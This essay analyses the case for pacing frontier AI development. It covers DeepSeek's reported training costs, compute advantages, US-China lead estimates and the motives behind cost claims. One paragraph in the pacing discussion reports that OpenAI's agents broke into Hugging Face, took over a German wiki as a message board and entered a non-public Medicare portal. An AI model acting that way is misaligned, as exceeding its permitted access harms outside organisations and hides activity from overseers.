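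Few people, if any, seem to argue directly from DeepSeek's low costs that slowing down would mean giving up little, though some come close. The blogger m4d3l1n3, in *Beyond DeepSeek*, uses R1 to argue against an arms race, but does so because racing is dangerous. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a race to spend billions on the biggest models may be a poor sales pitch. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, uses the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", which implies that enthusiasts would give up little by pacing, but for a reason unrelated to the price of training.

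One reason to doubt the argument is that much of the quality of cheap models may come from expensive ones. The AI Futures Project believes that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If so, banning the largest runs would eventually also prevent the cheap models that would have followed.

There is a better argument that restraint would require little sacrifice, and it doesn't depend on small labs being independent. Most pacing proposals let people keep using existing models, which Barnett thinks would reduce the economic cost of a slowdown and make it politically easier. Efficiency gains help because they make these models cheaper to run, so more people can afford to use them even if frontier development stops.

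Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is much more optimistic. He argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the world economy could double every year during a slowdown. But AI would keep improving for years under his plan, so his forecast is weak evidence about what a freeze at today's level would cost.

Investors would probably lose more than users. Barnett points out that companies are building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep getting more capable. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they favour it because they think racing is even more dangerous.

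The argument that pacing would sacrifice little is also hard to combine with the argument that the time to act is running out. If a medium-sized training run can produce nearly everything useful, it can probably produce much of what is dangerous too, so banning only the largest runs would prevent little harm. Anyone making both arguments has to explain why dangerous abilities would require large runs when useful ones don't. That may be true of automated AI research, but it is much less likely for hacking, because a model that can find the flaws in a hospital's software can help people fix them or exploit them.

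## The view that cheap training changes little because compute still decides

Some people think DeepSeek's training cost was about what the field should have expected, whereas those who find it alarming or liberating usually consider it a surprise. On the first view, the labs with the most chips will keep the lead because they can apply the same savings to much bigger runs. Amodei made this case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, long before he called for pacing. He was defending American limits on chip sales to China, but others have since used much the same reasoning to argue that America has room to slow down.

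### An expected point on the curve

Amodei starts by observing that models get smoothly better as labs spend more on training them. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Labs also keep finding ways to get more from each dollar. Most of these improvements multiply what a dollar buys by about 1.2, some by 2, and a rare one by 10. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of 1.68 a year. By 2025 his guess was a factor of about 4 a year.

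Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its best model at the time, some 7 to 10 months before DeepSeek trained V3, so he would expect from that trend that an equally good model would cost three or four times less by then. He also judges V3 to be worse than the American models, by about as much as if its training compute had been halved. On these estimates, V3 could have cost eight times less than Sonnet without beating the trend.

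Amodei says only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". Eight times $5.6 million is $45 million, so V3 was ahead of the trend only if Sonnet cost more than that. The weakest part of the eightfold estimate is a factor of two that rests on his own opinion of a competitor's model. Without it, the threshold falls to about $22 million, and V3 looks somewhat better than expected. Either way, the cost gap is far smaller than in the popular story that DeepSeek did for $6 million what had cost American companies billions.

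Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Anthropic's private figures. Better algorithms alone typically halve training costs every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year, and better hardware reduces them further. On that basis, the final training run for a model as good as GPT-4 should have cost about $3 million by early 2025. DeepSeek paid nearly twice as much, though for a model probably better than the original GPT-4.

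Amodei still praises DeepSeek's engineering and says his company noticed V3 a month before the public did. He considered it new that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected savings.

### Where the savings go

Amodei claims that when training gets cheaper, AI labs put all the savings into smarter models, and often increase their spending too, because a smarter model is worth so much more.

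Suppose a new method halves the cost of training and every lab adopts it. On Amodei's illustrative curve, a lab with $10 million goes from solving 40% of the coding tasks to about 46%, and a lab with $100 million goes from 60% to about 66%. The smaller lab can now build a model it couldn't afford before, but the larger lab is still 20 points ahead and can build a model that no lab could before. Just Security calls the larger lab's gain the "performance effect" and concludes that efficiency makes large computing clusters more important.

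This depends on what extra capability is worth. Say that a lab spends S on training, that its methods have efficiency m, and that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount to the model's value. Then, for some constant a,

profit = a × ln(m × S) − S

This is highest when S equals a, whatever m is, so the lab spends the same amount as before and the whole efficiency gain goes into a better model. The lab spends more if each tenfold step is worth more than the one before, and less if each step is worth less. In the second case, cheap training reduces the demand for chips.

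Amodei thinks the later steps are worth more. He writes that another factor of ten may be the difference between an undergraduate and a PhD student. Companies have since kept increasing their spending, which suggests that investors agree with him.

But investors could change their minds. Baker (2026), in *The Silicon Valley-Chinese AI Football Game is Tied 28-28*, writes that Chinese companies typically charge less than a fifth as much as American ones for models he considers about as good. If most customers settle for the cheaper models, the leading labs will struggle to pay for the next step, however valuable it would be. Compute would still decide who could build the best model, but perhaps nobody could afford to use it to build one.

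### What 2026 did to the forecasts

Several other writers reached similar conclusions in early 2025. In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, Brundage recalled that when he was at OpenAI, competitors matched each new model within a few years at most and typically within months. They usually spent much less money because they could build on published research. The companies with the most compute then benefited from these savings when they trained their next models. Brundage concluded that limits on chip exports mattered more than ever, but that America would never have a monopoly on superhuman AI because there is no secret ingredient to protect.

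Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) discussed the releases in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Winter-Levy noted that DeepSeek's chief executive had named access to computing power as the company's main obstacle. DeepSeek had also bought most of its chips when it was still legal to sell them to China. He thought the gap might reopen as American labs moved to newer chips that China couldn't buy. In July, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, went further and predicted that the gap in capability should widen if technical trends held and export controls increasingly hindered China.

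So far, Brundage's forecast has done better than the one of a widening gap. In January 2025 Amodei thought V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. In November 2026 the writer Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Amodei had also expected that several companies would be able to make good reasoning models only briefly, because spending on reinforcement learning would soon become enormous. Yet Chinese labs were still close behind nearly two years later.

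The gap in chips is much larger. Wang puts America's compute at about seven times China's, and Parrack puts it at nine times. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate of eleven times if Washington tightens its controls. If compute decides so much, one might expect America to lead by more than a few months.

A few months is actually about what one should expect in a field that moves this fast. Suppose that two labs have equally good methods, that one has k times as much compute, and that effective compute at both grows by a factor of h each year. The smaller lab then reaches the larger one's present level in

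t = log(k) / log(h) years.

If chips grow fourfold and efficiency threefold each year, their combined growth factor, h, is 12. A lab with nine times its rival's compute is then less than eleven months ahead. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which gives a lead of six months. These growth rates are only illustrative, but they show that a short lead doesn't prove compute is unimportant.

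Anthropic instead argues that Chinese labs have talented researchers but stay close to American labs by smuggling chips, renting banned ones in foreign data centres and distilling American models. It cites a case in which American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also says that clever algorithms cannot replace chips, because finding such algorithms takes many experiments, which require compute.

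There is decent evidence for the smuggling, but using it to explain a steady gap makes the forecast hard to refute, because supporters can also take a widening gap as proof that compute decides. If smuggling is hard to stop, a country's official share of the world's chips is a poor guide to its real advantage.

### How much slowing the lead could pay for

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes an early version of the argument that America can be cautious without losing its lead. It estimates that the safety rules people were proposing would set labs back by perhaps 1 or 2%, whereas America has a tenfold advantage in compute. The argument works well for modest rules, but pacing would slow a lab by far more than 2%.

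In an analysis for Forethought, a research organisation, Parrack considers a deliberate slowdown in which labs would cap the compute they use for research and development but continue to deploy their models. Parrack assumes that pacing would be good for safety and examines only whether America's strategic position would allow it.

The argument turns on how compute affects the speed of research. A lab with more chips can run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so doubling the chips doesn't double the speed. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when the two labs' models are equally capable. That is close to a square-root rule:

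relative research speed ≈ √(relative research compute)

An American lab could therefore cut its research compute to about 29% of its present level and still match its Chinese counterpart. Its research would run at slightly more than half its present speed, so two years of progress would take about 3.8 years. The additional 1.8 years are within the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes would greatly reduce the risk. Alternatively, the lab could keep twice as much research compute as its Chinese counterpart and progress about 1.4 times as fast. Its lead would keep growing, and it could still move over 40% of its present research compute to safety and security.

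Larsen and Dean propose cutting a lab's capabilities research from 64% of its compute to about 19%, a factor of 3.4. By Parrack's figures, an American lab that made this cut would only just keep up with a Chinese lab that continued to use 64%. Under a 15% cap, it would be about 10% slower than the Chinese lab, and its lead would gradually shrink. The figures therefore support a substantial slowdown, but they don't show that America could keep its lead if it paused alone for a long time.

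Parrack thinks America would keep a large advantage even if the Chinese labs caught up, because it could run about nine times as many AI workers across its economy and armed forces. That would be enough to field several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. If China put half its compute into research and America put in the same amount, America would have 17 times as much left as China (8.5 units to 0.5, where one unit is China's total compute).

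Running more copies would help less if the Chinese model were better, though, because nine competent programmers may not find a flaw that one brilliant programmer can exploit.

Parrack also suggests that pacing might hardly slow America, because haste causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, taken over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public Australian Medicare portal. The company had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity. But it is unclear how many of these setbacks a slower lab would have avoided.

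A stronger point is that a slowdown would give labs more time to protect their secrets. China could erase an American lead overnight by stealing a model's weights.

Parrack considers three objections. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies can't. The estimate of 3.5 to one compares single labs, so pooling would shrink the advantage. But if America has nine times China's compute, any American lab with more than a ninth of the American total would still have more than all of China. A lab with a quarter of the American total would have 2.25 times China's compute, and by the square-root rule its research would be 1.5 times as fast as China's.

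Another objection is that export controls might fail during the slowdown. If Chinese labs tripled their compute while American labs' compute stayed the same, the American advantage would fall from 3.5 to one to less than 1.2 to one, and American research would be only 8% faster. A longer slowdown increases this risk by giving China more time to obtain chips. China probably can't make enough of its own soon. Anthropic cites an analysis predicting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The greater danger is that Washington permits more sales or fails to stop smuggling, so whether American labs can slow down without losing their lead depends partly on American officials.

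Finally, America might lose its lead by accident, but if it noticed quickly, it could speed up again. A lab that was three months behind a rival and working 1.9 times as fast would catch up in a little over three months.

However, the figure of 1.9 assumes that both labs have equally capable models to help with their research. If the Chinese lab were ahead, its better models would speed up its research, and catching up could take much longer or become impossible. It might also keep its best model secret, so that the Americans would not know they had fallen behind. This is the most serious of the three objections because a mistake might be permanent. It is a good reason to keep some margin instead of slowing all the way to the Chinese pace.

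### Tighter chip controls or slower labs

Most people who argued in 2025 that compute was still decisive wanted to restrict China's supply of chips, not slow down American labs. Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He thought American companies would have that many chips and that, if export controls worked, China would not, because smugglers can hide $1 billion worth of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion.

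He hoped that this would leave America and its allies as the only countries with such AI, at least for a while. He added that a temporary lead might become a lasting one, since AI can help build smarter AI. By September 2026, he was citing AI's role in building its successors as a reason to slow down.

The two conclusions need different additional premises. The importance of compute supports tighter chip controls only if governments can enforce them and a larger American lead would make the world safer. Anthropic believes both. It thinks better enforcement and an end to distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that a close race would press companies to release models before testing them properly.

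The argument that the US can pace AI development without falling behind China assumes that American labs would use their compute advantage to slow down. With more chips than its Chinese counterpart, a lab such as Anthropic could halve its research speed and still keep up with it, but would quickly fall behind American competitors such as OpenAI, so pacing needs a rule that binds all American labs. The government would also have to value safety above a bigger lead. President Trump told Amodei in September that he wanted to stay ahead, and a president who wants the lead for its own sake has little reason to give up any of it for safety.

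The two policies can nonetheless support each other. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. On that view, anything that extends the lead, including chip controls, allows a longer slowdown. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a list from the Institute for Progress, likewise favours extending the American lead to gain time to manage the risks.

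Parrack's argument gives America more room to slow down than Amodei's rule does. Amodei counts the lead in months, and America can use each month only once. But if compute makes American research faster, labs can slow to the Chinese speed without losing any of their lead for as long as they have more chips. How long that works depends on how much of China's progress comes from American models. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that advocates of pacing should ask what the gap would become if America slowed.

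### Whether a lead makes agreement harder

Critics of this approach doubt that a country can build an overwhelming advantage over a rival and then expect the rival to cooperate. Bauschard accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he warns that Chinese leaders might act before a large American lead became permanent, for example by moving against Taiwan or disrupting American AI projects. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that America's aggressive approach risks conflict and undermines progress towards a global framework for AI safety.

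Bauschard also complains that people rarely explain what it means to lead in AI. America could have the best model while China had more AI in its factories, and a slightly better model wouldn't by itself increase drone production. This objection weakens the case for maximising the lead and suggests that pacing would sacrifice less, because falling a few months behind on test scores would matter less.

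An article in Lawfare argues that rough parity should make both countries less willing to race. If p is a country's chance of winning, W the value of winning and L the harm from losing, the race is worth

p × W − (1 − p) × L

to that country. If W and L are both 100, a country with a 90% chance of winning values the race at 80, while a country with an even chance values it at nothing. A cautious government would value an even race at less than nothing, since total victory and total defeat are equally likely.

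Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion, that a close race would make labs careless and safety talks less productive. Both views could be right, because deciding whether to race or sign an agreement is different from deciding how carefully to race. Parity gives each country a reason to want a joint slowdown, but it also makes each afraid to slow down alone. A country with a large lead can more easily slow down alone, but it has less to gain from a treaty. Its rival also has more reason to suspect that the treaty is meant to keep it behind.

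Salib expects China to refuse permanent second place, and wants America to be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. But the threat could work only if China believed that signing would end the pressure, and China would find that hard to believe if Washington kept tightening its chip controls to stay as far ahead as possible.

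## What the reported training costs include and leave out

The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 is a final-run cost, which covers only chip time. A lab's programme cost is everything it spends to make that run possible, including experiments, failed runs, staff, data, chips and buildings. People on every side of the pacing argument cite the $5.6 million, often as though a new lab could build such a model for that sum. The difference matters for pacing because thousands of organisations could probably find $5.6 million to carry on while the leaders slow down, but far fewer could find $200 million a year.

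### Where the $5.6 million comes from

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, chips that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. The H800 calculates as fast as Nvidia's H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, as Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and calculated a training cost of $5.576 million.

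These numbers are consistent with the others in DeepSeek's report. At the reported rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 2.664 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would supply that many in 54 days, which fits DeepSeek's statement that pretraining took less than two months. But a company could invent figures that agree with each other, so it helps to check the hours against the speed of the chips, which DeepSeek doesn't control.

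Pretraining V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual approximation. It used 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 9.6 billion seconds of chip time, so each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists the H800's rated speed as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.513 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise. DeepSeek mixed 8-bit arithmetic with more precise formats, and its chips ran at about 35% of the 16-bit rating, or 23% of the 8-bit rating. No lab gets the full rated speed in a large run, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Denain and Wu, who write for the research group Epoch AI, assume 15 to 35% for pretraining on these chips. DeepSeek's figure is therefore plausible, though it required good engineering.

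The check can't rule out that the run took longer than DeepSeek reported, but it does limit how much more it could have cost. If the chips ran at only 15% of their 16-bit speed and each chip-hour cost $3, the top of Denain and Wu's price range, pretraining would have cost about $18 million. For the cost to reach hundreds of millions, DeepSeek would have to have used far more data than it reported. Amodei pointed out that outsiders can verify the size of V3 but not the number of tokens, and doubling the tokens would double the cost. He still accepted the $6 million figure and objected only to how people were using it.

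The rent used to price V3's final training run is notional, because DeepSeek didn't rent the servers, as Data Center Dynamics notes in *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*. Rent is still a sensible way to price a run, since it roughly covers wear on the hardware, electricity and the building. But a lab that can't rent a suitable cluster has to buy one. Amodei guessed that 50,000 chips of this generation cost about $1 billion. At that price, the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used for the final run, which took just under two months, would cost about $41 million.

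Right after giving the total, DeepSeek wrote that it excluded the cost of "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a model to see whether that part helps. They may need to do this many times, usually on smaller models, before they trust a design enough to spend two months training it.

Two of V3's main features also came from DeepSeek's previous model, V2. One of them, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text. Patel and colleagues write that it took a team several months to develop. DeepSeek also transferred some reasoning ability into V3 from an early model in the R1 series, but its cost table has no entry for developing that model.

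Finally, the run went unusually well. DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model and repeat part of the training. A less experienced team using the same method would probably make some mistakes that add to the cost.

### R1's extra $294,000

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 without giving a training cost, then published one that September in a peer-reviewed paper in Nature. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, this was the company's first estimate for R1, and the training used 512 H800 chips.

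DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3's base model more training. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the $294,000 reported for R1 comes on top of the roughly $6 million for that base model, though some readers took the smaller figure to be the whole cost of a leading reasoning model.

BestHub's *DeepSeek-R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* gives a breakdown. DeepSeek spent 198 hours on R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor, and 80 hours on R1 itself, plus 5,000 GPU-hours on preparing training examples. With 512 chips, that comes to

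(198 + 80) × 512 + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 GPU-hours,

or $295,000 at $2 an hour. BestHub puts the number of chips at 648, which would give about $370,000. This is probably a garbled version of 64 machines with 8 chips each.

R1 added only about 5% to V3's GPU-hours. Amodei had guessed correctly in January that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap". Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek left the compute out of its first R1 paper because it would reveal a larger stock of chips. But the amount DeepSeek eventually published would have occupied 512 chips for less than 12 days, which would hardly have required a larger stock.

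The $294,000 figure is incomplete in the same way as the V3 figure. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that DeepSeek also used older A100 chips for preparatory work on a smaller prototype. The runs in BestHub's breakdown account for the full $294,000, so the figure apparently excludes the prototype work and any failed attempts.

The small figure is the right one, though, for a group that only wants to add a new ability to an existing model by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published V3's weights, so such a group can download the base model and pay only for the extra training. An outsider with a few hundred thousand dollars may be able to change what a model like V3 does, even though they couldn't train one. This is more relevant to misuse than to whether new labs can reach the frontier.

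### What DeepSeek spent beyond the final run

Patel and colleagues say that quoting the $6 million is like quoting the price of one part as the price of the whole product. They estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put the cost of its servers at $1.6 billion and of operating them at $944 million.

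These are outside estimates, and Amodei, who used the figure of 50,000 chips, said that nobody could be certain of it. Even if the estimates are right, $1.6 billion is also a poor estimate of V3's cost, because the chips last for years and DeepSeek shares them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came from. The two companies use them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. Running continuously, 50,000 chips supply 438 million GPU-hours a year. V3's final run used 0.6% of that, or about 3% of what the 10,000 H800s alone could supply.

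Company accounts provide better evidence of how much research precedes a final run. Two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu used published details of the labs' models to estimate the cost of their final runs, then compared those estimates with the disclosed spending. They allowed for a three-month delay between spending and release, since a lab pays for a model's development before releasing it.

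They found that final runs made up 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. At OpenAI in 2024, the share was 9.6%. For every dollar spent on final runs, MiniMax spent another $3.40 on experiments, generating training data, models it never released and other research. Z.ai spent another $7.10, and OpenAI another $9.40.

The estimates are quite uncertain. The share of MiniMax's spending that went to final training runs depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers the share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research on those models. Z.ai's accounts cover only the compute it rented for research. Final runs would probably make up a larger share if measured in FLOP instead of spending, because experiments tend to use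 chips less efficiently.

Still, only a large error would reverse the result for all three companies. The result is more surprising for the Chinese labs, because one might expect a lab that is catching up to copy what works and skip most of the experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites the Chinese labs' continued heavy spending on experiments as a sign that copying isn't enough.

If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, compute for V3 and the research behind it would have cost about $25 million to $58 million. This estimate is rough, because the shares describe a year's worth of models rather than one, and DeepSeek may be more economical than the other labs. Staff costs would be additional. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek has about 150 employees and report that it allegedly offered some candidates more than $1.3 million. Even at an average of $100,000 each,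 150 people would cost $15 million a year, almost three times as much as the training run.

A programme cost of $40 million to $100 million therefore seems reasonable, counting the chips at rental prices. The Decoder found estimates ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The lower estimates fit the final-run cost better, but a lab that first had to buy its own cluster and hire a team would need more money up front.

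### Comparing like with like

The popular comparison of DeepSeek's millions with American companies' billions matches the cost of a single training run against whole budgets. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, roughly 900 times the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final run, but that covered a year of experiments as well as final runs.

Comparing only the final training runs gives a much smaller gap. If Amodei's "a few $10M's" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet means $20 million to $50 million, it cost about four to nine times as much to train as V3, and the usual fall in training costs over time would explain much of the difference.

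GPT-4 is a worse comparison, although people often use it. CTV News reported that Altman's figure of more than $100 million was for what he called "foundational model training". It isn't clear whether he meant only the chip time for one run. GPT-4 was also almost two years old when DeepSeek released V3.

Renting 50,000 chips for a year at $2 per chip per hour would have cost DeepSeek and High-Flyer $876 million, a bit more than a sixth of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development. This figure overstates DeepSeek's research spending, since the two companies also used some of their chips for trading and serving customers. Amodei thought that DeepSeek had perhaps a third to a half as many chips as the major American labs, and concluded that its total spending was "not vastly different" from theirs.

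That conclusion doesn't apply to every Chinese lab. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute over a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models. If the training figure includes experiments, as it presumably does, Anthropic spent about 19 times as much as Z.ai and 29 times as much as MiniMax.

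Counting the whole programme makes cheap training look less revolutionary, but it is still cheap. A few hundred million dollars a year is far too much for a criminal group or nearly any university, but a large company or a medium-sized government can afford it. This supports the view that pacing requires agreement among a manageable number of organisations, at least while new models at or near the frontier require a programme of that size.

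Meanwhile, final runs at the frontier have become more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in its records to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP. By that estimate, Grok-3 used at least 30 times as much compute as V3, which was released less than two months earlier. At the training speed and GPU rental price that DeepSeek reported, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $160 million. Across Denain and Wu's full range of speeds and prices, it could cost from $120 million to $560 million.

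Epoch AI projects around 30 models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Company spending also suggests that final runs at the frontier now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's final runs in 2024, including the one for GPT-4.5, cost a total of about $500 million. If Anthropic divided its $4.1 billion in the same proportions as OpenAI, it spent roughly $400 million on final runs in 2025.

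These totals cover more than one model, so they aren't an exact price for the largest run, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that frontier training now costs $6 million. When DeepSeek published V3, at least one American company was already preparing a model that took far more compute than V3. V3 was cheap for its level of capability, which the frontier soon passed.

### DeepSeek V4 and the Kimi models

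DeepSeek has not kept up the practice of giving a price. The main text of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models in great technical detail but gives no GPU-hours, cluster size or training cost. It does give the parameters and tokens, as does *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from Moonshot. The same approximation as before gives the compute for pretraining:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Pretraining compute |
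|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as V3. That is just under the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and post-training equal to a little over 3% of pretraining would put it over. DeepSeek estimates that the model trails the best American models in reasoning by about three to six months.

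V4-Flash takes much less compute to run than V3, since it uses about a third as many parameters per token. But DeepSeek trained it on more than twice as many tokens, so its pretraining still took three quarters as much compute as V3's.

An unsupported figure of $5.2 million for training V4 has circulated online. AI Newspaper Today's *DeepSeek V4* repeats it without a source, and also states that the model uses 37 billion parameters per token and generates images and video. DeepSeek gives 49 billion for V4-Pro, and says in its report that it is still working on the ability to handle media other than text.

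The rumoured $5.2 million is also hard to believe for V4-Pro. At $2 an hour, it would buy 2.6 million GPU-hours. To finish pretraining within those hours, H800s would have to run at 69% of their rated 8-bit speed, three times the share that V3 achieved. At V3's speed and rental price, the job would cost about $16 million. DeepSeek may have used newer or cheaper chips, so this calculation is a check on the rumour, not an estimate of what the company paid.

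A similar rumour about Moonshot is more plausible. In November 2025, press reports put the training cost of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, at $4.6 million. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, replied that this was "not an official number", as Lv (2025) reports in *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*. Pretraining K2 at V3's training speed and GPU rental price would cost about $4.8 million, so the reported figure is about right for one run. Yang said the cost is hard to quantify because "a major part is research and experiments".

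Moonshot's next model, K3, was much larger than K2. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* relays that Moonshot measured a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2 and that K3 uses 104.2 billion parameters per token. With that many parameters, each token took 3.3 times as much compute to train on as it did for K2. If Moonshot had used only as many tokens as for K2, pretraining would have taken 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as V4-Pro.

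Moonshot, one of the labs most famous for cheap training, seems to have used its efficiency gains to build a better model instead of a cheaper one, as Amodei predicted companies would. According to GenAI Assembling, the company argued that developers of open models had neglected larger pretraining runs. It therefore thinks it needs to spend more, because open models would otherwise fall further behind the best closed ones.

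Pretraining is also becoming a smaller share of the final training run. DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours for V3's post-training, about 0.2% of its pretraining time. *DeepSeek V4*, an online comparison of the company's models, puts the equivalent share for a later version, V3.2, at more than 10%. For V4, DeepSeek first trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then used more than ten of them as teachers for a single model. Moonshot trained nine teachers for K3 and created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated computer environments where a model can practise tasks or take tests.

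Training V4 was also less smooth than training V3. DeepSeek reports sudden jumps in the model's error rate, which sometimes forced it to go back to an earlier saved version. Its remedy slowed training by about 20% while active, but DeepSeek needed it only for short periods. The approximation doesn't count repeated work, so the compute in the table is a low estimate for V4. The cost of data is also missing. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that DeepSeek names no specific datasets, which makes it hard to guess what collecting and filtering 33 trillion tokens cost.

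### Who would have to pay which price

Downloading V3 is free, and modifying it may cost closer to R1's $294,000. A lab training its own model of the same quality from a published recipe would have to pay at least the final-run cost, and would need chips, data and engineers who could make the recipe work. A lab that wants to get ahead of everyone else has to find an unpublished recipe, which requires most of a research programme.

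Cheaper final training runs therefore mostly help people repeat what others have done. To keep improving models while the leading labs wait, a lab would need to pay for experiments, and so far even the frugal labs have spent more on experiments than on final runs.

The choice of figure also affects how much spending a rule would cover. If OpenAI still divides its compute as it did in 2024, a rule that covers only final training runs would exclude about nine tenths of its spending on research and development compute.

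| Reported figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| V3: $5.6 million | Chip time for one final run, at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour | Earlier research, staff, data and the purchase of chips |
| R1: $294,000 | Extra training on top of V3's base model | The base model and preparatory work |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet: a few tens of millions | Training one model | Anthropic's wider research |
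| DeepSeek's servers: $1.6 billion | An outside estimate for a fleet shared with High-Flyer | Operating costs, staff and the share that V3 used |
| MiniMax: $141 million; Z.ai: $216 million; OpenAI: $5 billion | About a year of research and development compute, including final runs | Staff and the cost of serving users |
| Anthropic: $9.7 billion | Estimated total expenses for 2025 | Any division between individual models |
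| Kimi K2 Thinking: $4.6 million | A press figure, about right for one pretraining run | Research and experiments |
| DeepSeek V4: $5.2 million | Unknown, since the figure has no source | Unknown |

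## Whether the cost figures serve somebody's valuation

People on each side of the pacing argument have accused the other side of quoting costs for financial gain. Palmer Luckey, an American defence entrepreneur, alleged that DeepSeek's parent company used the $5.6 million figure to profit from a fall in Nvidia's shares. DeepSeek has since raised billions of dollars, and its reputation for efficiency may have helped. Critics of the American labs suspect them of stressing high costs and danger to protect their valuations before selling shares to the public.

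### The alleged bet against Nvidia

Palmer Luckey sold the headset maker Oculus to Facebook and later founded the defence company Anduril. On 28 January 2025, the day after AI shares crashed, he wrote on X that "the $5M number is bogus". IBTimes UK's *Palmer Luckey Accuses DeepSeek Of Lying About AI Model Costs* (2025) reproduces the post. He alleged that a Chinese hedge fund was pushing the number to slow investment in American AI startups, profit from bets against companies such as Nvidia, and hide breaches of sanctions. He most likely meant High-Flyer, the fund DeepSeek came from.

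A fund can bet against a company by short selling, which means borrowing its shares, selling them, and buying them back after the price falls. On 27 January, Nvidia fell 17%, and an index of chip companies fell 9.2%, its worst day since March 2020. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Has Spent Over $500 Million on Nvidia Chips* relays an estimate from the data firm S3 Partners that short sellers made $6.75 billion. Nvidia rose 8.8% the next day, recovering a little over two fifths of the loss.

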